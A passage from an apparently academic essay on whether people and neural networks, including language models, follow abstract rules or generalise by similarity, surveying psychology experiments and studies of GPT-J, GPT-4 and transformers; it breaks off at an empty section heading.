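Sellars's category fits trained networks better than either alternative it was meant to replace. Its main weakness is that a history of correction may not determine which pattern the learner picked up. Every correction the horse classifier received fitted the aim of recognising horses, but the classifier learned to rely on the watermark. Sellars's account also makes the difference between Single and Patchwork irrelevant. If the same trainers had shaped both models' answers to fit the same rule, both would be pattern-governed, whereas an exact copy of Single that arose by chance would not be.

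### Whether training gives a model a standard

A language model's training involves several standards. The first is the text it learns to predict, which includes both careful and careless reasoning. Developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its replies, and users later correct it in conversation.

Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, applies to language models three conditions for following a rule that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot derived from Wittgenstein. A rule-follower must act in a social environment, must have been trained with examples, rewards or punishments, and must attach "normative weight" to the rule, so that it gives an answer because the answer is correct. Natarajan accepts that language models meet the first two conditions, but denies that they attach normative weight to anything.

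The argument uses an imaginary model, Medieval Chinchilla, whose training texts all put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Natarajan claims that it would reject Galileo's evidence. If engineers edited the model to put the Sun at the centre, it would still hold that the Sun goes round the Earth, because real models often fail to adjust related beliefs when developers edit one. Natarajan concludes that models like these cannot reason genuinely, even in principle.

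This conclusion is too strong. Many of Galileo's contemporaries who could reason also rejected his evidence. The failures of an editing technique don't show how a model responds to arguments. Natarajan also infers what a model can't do from its training to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

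It is still reasonable to ask for normative weight, and correcting the model in conversation is one way to look for it. Suppose a user tells the model that one eccentric player is poor evidence about a chess club, and the model withdraws its claim. This looks like respect for a standard, unless the model would have withdrawn a well-supported claim just as quickly, in which case it was deferring to the user. A model that respects the standard should also be able to apply the correction to the town and the firm, and to notice when the user makes the same mistake. If the model's weights are fixed, the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation or any notes the system keeps, so the model can respond to a standard without learning it in the way Ryle's chess-playing boy does.

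The practice view has difficulty explaining how a model could follow the rule of generalising from one case. Careful reasoners reject that rule as a general policy, and people who rate a model's replies would presumably mark them down for using it. By their standard, the model that calls the whole chess club eccentric is breaking a rule about evidence rather than following a rule of its own. To say that it follows a bad rule, a defender of the practice view would have to find a community that teaches that rule, or show that the model treats departures from it as mistakes.

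### Chalmers's proposal and the language-model debate

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The ideal would be a "thought log", which for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. Recording only which ideas are active wouldn't be enough, because a system that represents people in some group being refused loans might believe that this happens or be trying to make it happen.

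Chalmers doesn't think behaviour alone should determine what goes in the log. He would also use the network's weights, internal activity, history and environment. But he borrows some flexibility from the behavioural views by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal in this sense.

A thought log might not reveal whether a system follows a rule of reasoning. The logs for Single and Patchwork could both contain the judgements that one player is eccentric and that the club is eccentric, with a link marking the first as the reason for the second. Carroll's argument gives us reason not to expect the rule to appear as another entry. Chalmers suggests that a log could also record the mechanism behind each attitude, and only this addition would distinguish the two models.

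In a separate talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that let people discuss how a model behaves without settling whether it has real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes such states too easy to have. For example, ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model's beliefs are real. Dennett and Schwitzgebel could reply that ELIZA stops behaving as if it were curious after a few exchanges, but they would have to accept that a system that never stopped did want to know more.

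Millière and Buckner report a bolder behavioural argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who say that people ordinarily and reliably recognise when someone answers a question, and that language models answer questions too. Since answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, they argue, we are justified in attributing those to the models as well. A sceptic will reply that models "answer" only in a thinner sense that doesn't involve beliefs. Millière and Buckner think that whether language models reason depends partly on how reasoning is defined. If it requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, as Boghossian proposed, the case that they reason is weak. If it requires only procedures that work the same way whatever the subject, the evidence is increasingly favourable, and Millière and Buckner want researchers to test this by looking inside the models.

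Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that examining a system's internals can't replace a wide range of behavioural tests. They distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Either state could guide what a system says, and they doubt that current methods of reading a network's internal states can tell the two apart. Behavioural tests can, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations. A model might call the chess club eccentric when a user wants a funny story, but decline to do so when the user is deciding whether to let the club rent a hall. Tests that only asked for funny stories would miss this difference.

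## Behavioural tests for rule use in people

Decades before language models existed, psychologists were designing behavioural tests to find out whether people who reason correctly apply an abstract rule or recall a similar problem and answer the new one in the same way.

In 1992, Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules. They argued that people do use several, including modus ponens and the law of large numbers. According to that law, a large random sample's average is likely to be closer to the whole group's average than a small sample's is. A fair coin, for example, comes up heads at least 70 per cent of the time in about one in six runs of ten tosses, but in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of a hundred. Someone who judges a whole chess club by one player ignores this law.

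The table shows what each criterion predicts for people who apply a rule and for people who rely on remembered cases. Hahn and Chater reassessed most of this evidence in 1998, and the last column gives their view.

| Criterion | People applying a rule should | People relying on remembered cases should | Hahn and Chater's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar material | do as well as on familiar material | do worse | Success counts against some theories of memory but doesn't establish a rule |
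| Abstract material | do as well as on concrete material | do worse | People may also store cases abstractly |
| Exceptions | sometimes apply the rule to them, especially early in learning | make mistakes mainly near similar cases | Systems without rules make such mistakes too |
| Number of rules | do worse when a problem needs more rules | show no such pattern | Tests a particular set of rules, not rules in general |
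| Priming | do better just after using the same rule | do better only after a similar case | Shows abstract representation, not rules |
| Verbal reports | sometimes mention the rule | mention earlier cases | Useful if other measures agree |
| Abstract training | improve after learning the bare rule | gain little without examples | Not discussed as a test |
| Training in another domain | improve as much as after training in the same domain | improve mainly in the domain they trained in | Shows abstract representation, not rules |

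### Unfamiliar and abstract problems

Suppose someone who has never come across a gorp reads "If the shape is a gorp, it is blue" and "The shape is a gorp". She can conclude that the shape is blue by applying modus ponens, but she has no memories of gorps to rely on. People find this inference easy, and in experiments nearly everyone draws it even when the conditional links arbitrary letters and numbers. Modus ponens therefore does well on the first two criteria.

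The evidence that people use the law of large numbers is more mixed. In 1983, Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine exploring a remote island. When one sample of a new element, "floridium", conducted electricity, people concluded that nearly all floridium does. When one member of an unknown tribe was obese, they were much less willing to generalise to the rest of the tribe, but their estimates rose as they heard about more obese members. People treated sample size sensibly in both cases, though they couldn't have remembered either floridium or the tribe. But people also apply the law more readily to sports and games of chance than to other people's personalities, which a rule user shouldn't do according to the first criterion. Smith and colleagues could reply that people have the rule but don't always notice that it applies, which is plausible but makes the criterion much harder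 to fail.

Some researchers went further and defined rule use as treating old and new items alike. This definition excludes people who learn a rule and then practise it. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe how people who first work out answers later retrieve them from memory, which gives them an advantage on problems they have seen before. A child who works out 7 × 6 by repeated addition will eventually remember 42. She will then be faster at 7 × 6 than at 7 × 23, but this doesn't mean she never had a rule for multiplying or can no longer use it.

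Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed in 1991 that memories can interfere even while people are using a rule. They taught people the "builder" rule, which requires at least two of three features. The rule classified every animal in the experiment correctly, but people still took longer and made more mistakes with new animals that looked like remembered animals from the other category. These new animals were diagnostic cases, test inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. The rule and the resemblance predicted different categories, and both influenced people's responses.

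Hahn and Chater warn that even a clear result from a diagnostic case can refute one hypothesis without establishing its rival. If resemblance to remembered animals has no effect, people may be applying a rule, but they may also be comparing each new animal with a single prototype. An effect of resemblance may mean that people are comparing the new animal with remembered ones, but a simple network that stores no animals could behave the same way.

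Memory tests can provide further evidence, because people who classify animals by comparing them with remembered ones should usually be able to say which animals they have seen before. In 1988, Robert Nosofsky explained both people's classifications and their recognition judgements with one theory of stored examples. Hahn and Chater consider this strong evidence that people classify by similarity. Failure to find such a theory would be weaker evidence against similarity, because people might use separate memories for the two tasks or store the animals in too little detail to recognise them.

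### Exceptions and extra steps

Children who say "goed" instead of "went" have probably not heard anyone else say it. The usual explanation is that they have learned to add "-ed" but haven't yet learned which verbs are exceptions. Smith and colleagues expected people learning a rule of reasoning to make a similar mistake, applying the rule to cases it doesn't cover.

Modus ponens is hard to test this way because it has few exceptions, if any. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee proposed some in which one conditional contains another. In an example of this type, someone spins a pointer on a dial numbered 1 to 3, and the result is 1. It seems true that if the result had been odd, then if it had not been 1, it would have been 3. The result was odd. But it doesn't seem to follow that if it had not been 1, it would have been 3, because it could have been 2. If McGee is right, someone who draws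 that conclusion applies modus ponens where it fails.

Cases where a larger sample adds nothing are easier to find. For example, one taste is enough to tell that the sea is salty, so someone who insisted on a hundred would be overapplying the law of large numbers. The floridium answers suggest that people usually avoid this mistake.

Hahn and Chater point out that theories based on remembered examples also predict some mistakes like "goed", because a new or half-remembered verb may sound like verbs that take "-ed". Networks that neither apply rules nor compare cases can also make these mistakes. Evidence from reading after brain damage has the same problem. Some patients can still read regularly spelled words but not exceptions such as "yacht", while others can no longer sound out unfamiliar words. Researchers took this as evidence of separate stores for spelling rules and exceptions. These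 patterns may show that reading uses two routes, but neither route has to contain rules.

Hahn and Chater suggest another test, which they thought nobody had tried. Suppose someone learns that a category includes anything that is "not red or a triangle", but later remembers the rule as "red or not a triangle". The correct rule excludes only red things that aren't triangles, while the garbled one excludes only triangles that aren't red, so she will be wrong about both kinds of object, whatever their size or texture. If she had instead stored examples and misremembered one small red square, her mistakes should mostly involve small red squares and similar objects. A prototype theory could also explain widespread mistakes, since she might have misremembered the prototype.

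The fourth criterion concerns problems that need several rules. Suppose that a key is either in the drawer or in the coat, that it isn't in the drawer, and that if it is in the coat, Ann has it. A reasoner first has to work out that the key is in the coat, a step that Evans, in *Deductive Reasoning*, calls disjunction elimination, and can then use modus ponens to conclude that Ann has it. Experiments by Martin Braine, Lance Rips and others found that people generally have more difficulty with arguments that need more steps of this kind. These results support modus ponens as one of the rules, but they provide little evidence about the law of large numbers, which people usually apply in a single step.

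The number of steps depends on which rules a person has. Someone with a ready-made rule for the whole argument about the key would need only one step. Hahn and Chater add that particular similarity theories also predict which problems will take longer. Difficulty can therefore be evidence for a particular list of rules, but the general claim that people use rules doesn't predict which problems will be hard.

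### Priming and verbal reports

Doing something once often makes it easier to do again soon afterwards, an effect called priming. Langston and colleagues looked for it in the selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a conditional. Some conditionals expressed permissions, such as being allowed to do something after meeting a requirement, and others expressed obligations. People did better when the previous problem was of the same type, even if its wording was different. These results concern rules about permission and obligation, so they aren't direct evidence that people use modus ponens or the law of large numbers.

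Hahn and Chater think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. People may have applied a general rule about permission twice, or stored the first problem with the label "permission" and noticed that the second deserved the same label. Similarly, people find a sentence easier to produce or understand just after one with the same grammatical structure. They could be reusing a grammatical rule, or they could have stored the earlier sentence together with its structure.

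This objection depends on their definition of a rule as something more abstract than the case it applies to. If the stored problem and the new problem are equally abstract, comparing them is still a judgement of similarity. Priming shows that people represent something beyond the surface wording, but it doesn't show how they use it.

Verbal reports give more evidence that people use the law of large numbers than that they use modus ponens. In many of the experiments on the law of large numbers, people explained their answers in their own words, and the researchers checked whether they mentioned chance or the size of the sample. People who use modus ponens usually just state the conclusion, which they would do whether they applied the rule, had it built in or recalled a similar argument. Hahn and Chater find reports most convincing when other measures agree with them. They cite John Anderson's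 computer models of people learning to program, which he based partly on what the learners said and which also matched the learners' performance. But in other experiments, people reported rules that they had not followed.

### Learning a rule from urns and balls

The best evidence that people use the law of large numbers as a rule comes from training. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes a woman called Catherine, who tends to be disappointed when she returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal. The statistical explanation is that one meal is a small sample. An excellent meal probably came from a restaurant that is only very good on average, so the next one will probably be worse, even if the chef hasn't changed and Catherine doesn't expect too much. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues found in 1986 that people could learn to reason this way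 in less than an hour. Teachers can explain the law using only urns of coloured balls, without mentioning restaurants, and someone who could only compare new restaurants with remembered ones would gain nothing from that lesson.

Fong and colleagues also found that training on examples from one domain helped people about as much in other domains, as the eighth criterion requires. In a later experiment, some of the benefit in the untrained domain had faded after two weeks. To test people outside the classroom, they phoned students from a statistics course at home for what they said was a survey about sport. They asked, for example, why some baseball players have extraordinary batting averages two weeks into the season but nobody keeps one up until the end. Students near the end of the course were more likely than beginners to mention chance or sample size in some of their answers.

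Longer training has broader effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry had little effect. This suggests that the improvement came from statistical ideas in the courses, not just from more years of study.

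Training can't provide similar evidence for modus ponens because people already use it almost perfectly. Lessons in formal logical rules more generally did not improve people's reasoning, even immediately afterwards, according to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants. Lessons in "pragmatic reasoning schemas", abstract rules organised around goals such as regulating what people may do, still helped a week or two later. The summary includes a simple version of the law of large numbers among these schemas, so people's success in learning that law is poor evidence that they also use the rules in logic textbooks.

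Hahn and Chater don't assess abstract training as a test of rule use, but another part of their argument helps explain why it is a good one. A system that relies on stored cases can learn from more cases, but it can't directly use a general statement about a whole domain. A rule-based system can add that statement to its rules. So if someone hears only the law of large numbers and then reasons better about restaurants, memory for cases can't easily explain the improvement.

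But a student might remember the urn of coloured balls as an example and treat a restaurant's meals as its balls, without following a rule. Hahn and Chater think this is realistic because of experiments on "artificial grammars", sets of made-up rules for ordering letters. People memorise strings such as MSSX without hearing the rules, then judge whether new strings follow them. Even when the new strings use different letters, people do slightly better than chance. They may have learned some of the rules, but they could also notice that FEER has the same pattern as MSSX, with a repeated letter in the middle. Computer models that only make such comparisons do at least as well as people.

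### Going beyond the remembered cases

Hahn and Chater find stronger evidence against similarity in experiments on extrapolation, which is not among the eight criteria. People learn, for example, to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. Suppose the correct times are one second for a 1 cm shape, two seconds for 2 cm and three seconds for 3 cm, and the learner then sees a 6 cm shape. If she copies her response to the most similar shape she remembers, she will press for three seconds, and averaging her remembered responses can't give a longer time. If she applies the rule "one second per centimetre", she will press for six seconds. In experiments like this, people extend their responses beyond the range they practised.

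If the learner stored each example as "one second per centimetre", as a defender of similarity could suggest, she would have a relation that applies to shapes of any size. Using it on the new shape would be hard to distinguish from applying a rule.

A network with one input, one output and one connection could also get the answer right by multiplying the shape's size by the connection's weight. Training on the three examples would bring the weight to 1, so the network would give 6 × 1 = 6 seconds for the new shape. It doesn't follow a rule by Hahn and Chater's definition, because it never matches the shape against a stored condition. Davies might still credit it with tacit knowledge of the rule, since the same weight helps produce every response. The experiment can rule out copying from remembered cases, but whether the network is an alternative to rule-following depends on which standard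 we accept.

Other striking generalisations are easier to explain without rules. In reversal experiments, people or animals learn one response to one set of items and a different response to another set. The experimenter then repeatedly swaps the correct responses. Eventually the learners need only a few examples after a swap to change their responses to all the other items. They might have formed a rule about each set, but they could also still be comparing items with remembered ones and exchanging the two responses.

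### Why particular theories are easier to test

Most of these experiments try to determine whether people use rules or similarity. Hahn and Chater call this the problem of class distinguishability, because rule-based and similarity-based theories each form a class. Specific distinguishability is the easier problem of telling apart two fully specified theories.

The difference shows up even in a very small experiment. Suppose a person remembers two animals:

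- a builder with long legs, an angular body, spots and brown fur
- a non-builder with long legs, a round body, no spots and green fur

The participant then sees an animal with long legs, an angular body, no spots and green fur. If she follows the rule that an animal is a builder when it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots, she will call it a builder. If she instead counts shared features, she will call it a non-builder, because it shares two features with the builder she remembers and three with the non-builder. Her answer can therefore distinguish between these two theories.

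This test can't distinguish rules from similarity in general. If she answers "builder", she may be comparing animals but giving body shape three times as much weight as each other feature. The new animal then scores 1 + 3 = 4 against the builder and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 against the non-builder. If she answers "non-builder", she may be using the rule that builders have spots, which fits both animals she remembers. Either answer refutes one of the original theories but leaves other theories of the same kind possible.

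Hahn and Chater think this problem is especially serious in psychology because saying that someone uses a rule, or uses similarity, predicts almost nothing without further details. A rule account has to specify the rule, and a similarity account has to specify which features the person notices and how much each one counts. Researchers can usually adjust these details after an unexpected result, unless they commit to two complete theories before the experiment. Hahn and Chater still accept that several imperfect tests pointing the same way can make a persuasive case for one class of theory, as Smith and colleagues had argued.

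Steven Sloman proposed a different test. He argued that people have an associative system and a rule-based one, and that feeling drawn to contradictory answers is evidence of both. His main example was Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Between 80 and 90 per cent of people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right if "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers. People who accept the argument often still feel drawn to their first answer.

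In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer (1996) objects that such conflicts have several possible causes. Some people take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which makes their answer reasonable. In other puzzles, both answers may come from formal rules, such as logic and a statistical method for choosing between hypotheses. Gigerenzer recommends an explicit definition, for example that an inference is associative only if shared features or closeness in time can explain it. Such a definition would bring Sloman's broad contrast closer to a test between particular theories.

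### Pothos's single scale

The two classes may be hard to separate because they are opposite ends of one scale, as the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos proposed in 2005. He suggested that people classify a thing by comparing its relevant properties with those of a category. He calls this process a rule if only a few of the properties determine the result, and overall similarity if most of them count about equally. In the experiment with the two animals, giving more weight to body shape gradually turns an overall comparison into the rule that angular animals are builders.

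The proposal explains why rules seem more certain than similarity judgements. Somebody who checks each property correctly 95 per cent of the time will check ten in a row correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. It also explains why rule users cope with unfamiliar material, since most of what is new in it doesn't affect the result. Pothos can place Allen and Brooks's participants along the scale, because they relied mainly on the features in the rule but hadn't learned to ignore the others.

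Hahn replied that Pothos's definition confuses a process with the evidence for it. She imagined two people, A and B, who have seen the string MSSX and must classify MSSSX. A counts how many letters she would have to add, remove or change to turn one string into the other, and accepts the new string because only one change is needed. B accepts it because she has learned a grammar that allows any number of S's in the middle. Both look at every letter, so the number of properties they use doesn't distinguish them. A longer string such as MSSSSSSX does, because B will still accept it, while A may find it too different. But B uses the same method for both strings. On Pothos's definition, her first judgement looks equally like a rule and like similarity, and her method becomes a rule only when the researcher adds the longer string.

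Pothos answered that a label properly applies only to a set of judgements, and that more judgements let researchers describe the process more accurately. Hahn can ask what the description is accurate about, if not the method B was using all along. Pothos would have a better answer if he counted what B *would* do with every string, as Schwitzgebel does with belief. The longer string would then reveal a difference between A and B that existed before the test, and adding another question wouldn't change B's method.

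## Rule and similarity tests on neural networks

Researchers who train their own network can choose every example it learns from, which psychologists can't do with people. They can then test the network on cases where rules and similarity predict different answers. The best-known early argument about rules in networks was about a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs.

### The past-tense dispute

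In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko argued that a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch" can't have memorised it, so she must know a rule, even if only unconsciously. Many researchers drew the same conclusion about children who add "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that treated unfamiliar verbs in much the same way, although nobody had written a rule into it. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule even though it comes from balls of wax pressing against each other and the rule isn't written anywhere in the wax.

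The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's present tense and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with an adjustable connection from every input unit to every output unit. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For a while the network favoured regularised forms, such as "comed", for irregular verbs it had previously got right. Children go through a similar stage. With more training, the network favoured the correct forms again.

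Rumelhart and McClelland then tested their network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among its strong responses. For "cling", it produced both "clung" and "clinged". Some of its mistakes were very unlike a child's, such as "membled" for "mail".

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince raised eight objections to Rumelhart and McClelland's network. Among other things, they argued that it couldn't represent certain words, failed to master the English past tense, and could learn rules that no human language contains. They also rejected Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of why children start saying words like "bringed". In the simulation, this stage began when the share of irregular verbs in the training set dropped suddenly from 80 to 20 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their training made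 the change more abrupt than it is for children, but thought it roughly realistic because young children's vocabularies grow very rapidly.

The network showed that Berko's inference was unsafe, because a system can extend a pattern to new words without a stored rule, but it didn't show that children lack such a rule. Pinker and Prince later stressed that they had never denied that such networks could in principle learn the past-tense rule. They wanted to know what people learn and how. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate.

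### Daxes and feps

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test that varies the training but keeps the final question the same. In their illustration, a learner has to work out that green things are called "daxes" and purple things are called "feps", whatever their shape. The final question is always what to call a green circle, which never appears in training.

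| Condition | Training examples | A learner using only colour says | A learner comparing all features says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond: dax; purple circle: fep | (the examples don't favour colour over shape) | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep; purple circle: fep | dax | either |

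In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner learns more easily. Dasgupta and colleagues expected people to answer "fep", because people tend to classify objects by shape.

The zero-shot condition contains no circles, so it tests whether the learner has discovered that colour matters and can handle a new shape. The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles. Purple things are still feps, so a learner that relies on colour has no reason to change its answer. But a learner that compares all features faces a conflict, because the green circle has the colour of a dax and the shape of some feps.

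Dasgupta and colleagues calculate two measures from the learner's accuracy, which here means how often it calls green circles "daxes":

- feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5
- exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a network scores 40 per cent after cue-conflict training, 95 per cent after zero-shot training and 65 per cent after partial exposure. Its feature-level bias is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, a slight preference for shape. Its exemplar bias is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. If it had scored 94 per cent after partial exposure, its exemplar bias would be only 0.01, and Dasgupta and colleagues would call its generalisation rule-based. The subtraction separates the effect of the purple circles from any trouble learning the colours or handling a new shape. A network that scored 65 per cent after both zero-shot training and partial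 exposure would have such trouble, but its exemplar bias would be zero.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measure on systems they already understood, using points on a plane instead of coloured shapes. A linear classifier, which can only separate the two labels with a straight line, had an exemplar bias of zero. A Gaussian process, which labels a new point mainly according to the training points near it, had a high exemplar bias, and the bias rose further when they made the process depend on closer neighbours. A very small neural network fell between the two, and wider networks had a higher exemplar bias.

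They then trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the presence of the word "film" in place of shape. It scored 84 per cent in the zero-shot condition and 30.1 per cent after partial exposure, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54. Some of this bias probably comes from a feature preference, since a learner that weighed sentiment and the word "film" equally should score about 50 per cent after partial exposure. The network's cue-conflict score of 19.7 per cent confirms that the word was much easier for it to learn than the sentiment.

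Networks that classified photographs of faces also did worse after partial exposure, even when Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for feature preferences. One network classified blond men as men 75 per cent of the time when its training set contained no blond people, but only 60 per cent of the time when the set included blond women. The added photographs were consistent with what the network had already learned, but they changed how it classified new ones.

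"Rule-based" has a weaker meaning here than it had for Hahn and Chater, who required a system to match each case against a stored rule. A linear classifier counts as perfectly rule-based on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, though it contains only weights. So would a system that stored every training example and copied the label of the one closest in colour. The term describes generalisation in which few features decide the answer, much as Pothos proposed for people. If a system passes the zero-shot test, an exemplar bias near zero therefore rules out that it compares all features equally. This result doesn't show whether the system has a stored rule, a suitable set of weights or a memory for examples that ignores shape.

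### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

A language model can learn from examples during training, which change its weights, or from examples in the prompt, which leave its weights fixed. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data. When the transformers had learned the examples during training, they relied entirely on the one feature that predicted the label. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, the transformers gave each of the two competing labels about equally often, as a learner that compared all features would. The researchers removed this difference by training a transformer on prompts that required it to use a single feature.

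Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using colour and shape words in the prompt and nonsense words as labels. Because the model already tended to generalise by colour, they compared its answers with a control condition in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The model relied on the predictive feature more than in the control condition, so its generalisation was partly rule-based. This effect was smaller in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion. They suggest that ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, but only larger models learn them.

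These results are evidence against the idea that transformers have one inherent way of generalising. They also limit what a user can learn by prompting a model. If a model generalises in a certain way from one eccentric chess player described in the prompt, it may not have generalised in the same way from the chess players in its training text.

### Selfishness and availability

Large language models have usually seen too much text for researchers to control their examples. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues instead chose GPT-J, whose training text is public, and asked it to turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness" (*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

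Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always form nouns with "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". A rule and an analogy with known words predict the same nouns for these adjectives, so testing them can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" are more useful because they vary in which suffix they take.

Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in the training text. They fitted two simpler programs to the real words in that text. The rule program works out patterns such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy program stores the known words and chooses the noun ending whose words are most similar overall to the new one. Each program had two versions, one that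 counted each known word once and one that counted every occurrence. The table shows how often each version chose the same noun as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
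| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the predictions can differ. Both rule programs choose "pepulativity". "Manipulative" is a close neighbour, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program that counts every occurrence therefore chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

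Analogy has a fairly small advantage in the table. For "-ous", the best analogy program matches GPT-J on about two more words in fifty than the best rule program. For "-ive", its lead over the rule program that counts every occurrence isn't statistically significant. All four programs differ from GPT-J on roughly a third of these adjectives, so none of them fully explains how GPT-J chooses.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerned real words. They measured how much more probable GPT-J made the noun that occurs in its training text, such as "selfishness", than the one that doesn't, such as "selfishity". The gap was larger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for nouns that occur ten times or fewer, even for the most regular adjectives. If a rule produced all the regular nouns afresh, the frequency of a particular noun shouldn't matter, so they concluded that GPT-J doesn't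 use a rule for any of these endings.

This is good evidence against a rule that works without help from memory. But a system could have a rule and also remember common words. Someone who knows that "-ish" adjectives take "-ness" will still find "selfishness" more familiar than "friquishness". To eliminate this possibility, the researchers would need to show that memory also accounts for how GPT-J treats new regular words, but the rule and analogy programs agree on those words.

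The study also compared GPT-J with 22 English speakers. The analogy program that counted each word once matched the speakers' choices best, which suggests that people don't give common words extra weight. GPT-J matched them less well, and GPT-4 did even worse on the variable adjectives, agreeing with the majority of speakers on only 44 per cent of those ending in "-ive" and 40 per cent of those ending in "-ous". So even if people and language models both use analogy here, they probably rely on different analogies.

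### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) of Brown University gave language models a task from an earlier experiment with people. The learner sees a small set of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, says which are "wudsy", and is then told the right answers. A correct answer usually depends on combining features logically. After 25 sets, or about 75 objects, the learner should have a good idea of what "wudsy" means.

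Of the 112 possible meanings, 34 combined an object's own features, as in "blue or small", and the other 78 also involved the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". On the last quarter of the objects, people were right 93.2 per cent of the time for the first kind and 79.2 per cent for the second. GPT-4 scored 98.7 and 73.7 per cent, and the much smaller Gemma-7B scored 96.9 and 78.4. These models are old now, but their results refute the claim that a network needs built-in logical operations to learn such rules about as well as people do.

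High accuracy doesn't show which rule a learner has found, so Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write down its rule before labelling each set. For the simpler rules, 96.3 per cent of its labels agreed with the rule it had written. But its final rule was equivalent to the correct one in only 44.1 per cent of cases, while a program that searches for short logical formulas reached 82.4 per cent.

GPT-4's rules also tended to be long. For "circle or blue", it wrote "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is equivalent because blue, yellow and green are the only colours. For "unique blue object", it wrote "small blue (rectangle or triangle)". That rule fitted 82 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had seen, but it doesn't refer to the other objects in the set. GPT-4 never found an equivalent of any rule that involved those other objects.

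Loo and colleagues think GPT-4's labels and written rules probably came from a shared representation. Another explanation is that GPT-4 wrote a rule and then used that sentence to choose the labels. Its accuracy on the simpler rules fell from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent when it had to write the rule first, so this requirement may have changed how it solved the task.

The researchers also compared the model's learning with people's, object by object. They adjusted some of Gemma-7B's weights to fit people's answers, then tested it on new lists of objects. Its answers accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and it often made mistakes at the same points as people did. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, its answers accounted for only 57.6 per cent, so the close match wasn't just a result of learning the rules well.

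To check whether the adjusted model had learned a separate trick for each rule, Loo and colleagues left 20 of the rules out of the adjustment. The model matched people's answers to those rules about as well as before, but the adjustment barely helped with rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that none of the other rules used. These results make separate tricks unlikely and suggest that the model reuses some components across rules, but they don't show what those components are. Loo and colleagues point out that when GPT-4 writes "large or blue", its "or" might work like the logical operation or only resemble it. They expect the best evidence to come from studying the networks' internal workings.

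### Clean shoes and dirty feet

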